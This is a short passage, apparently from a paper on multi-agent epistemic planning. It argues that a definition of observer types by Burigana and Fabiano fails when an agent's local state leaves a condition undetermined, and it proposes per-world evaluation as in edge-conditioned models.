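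Another problem arises if Anne is the one planning. Her local state designates worlds where Bob understands French and worlds where he doesn't, so neither q nor ¬q is true in it. Bob then has no observer type under the definition, although Burigana and Fabiano state that every agent gets exactly one. Evaluating the conditions at each world, as edge-conditioned models do, would solve both problems.
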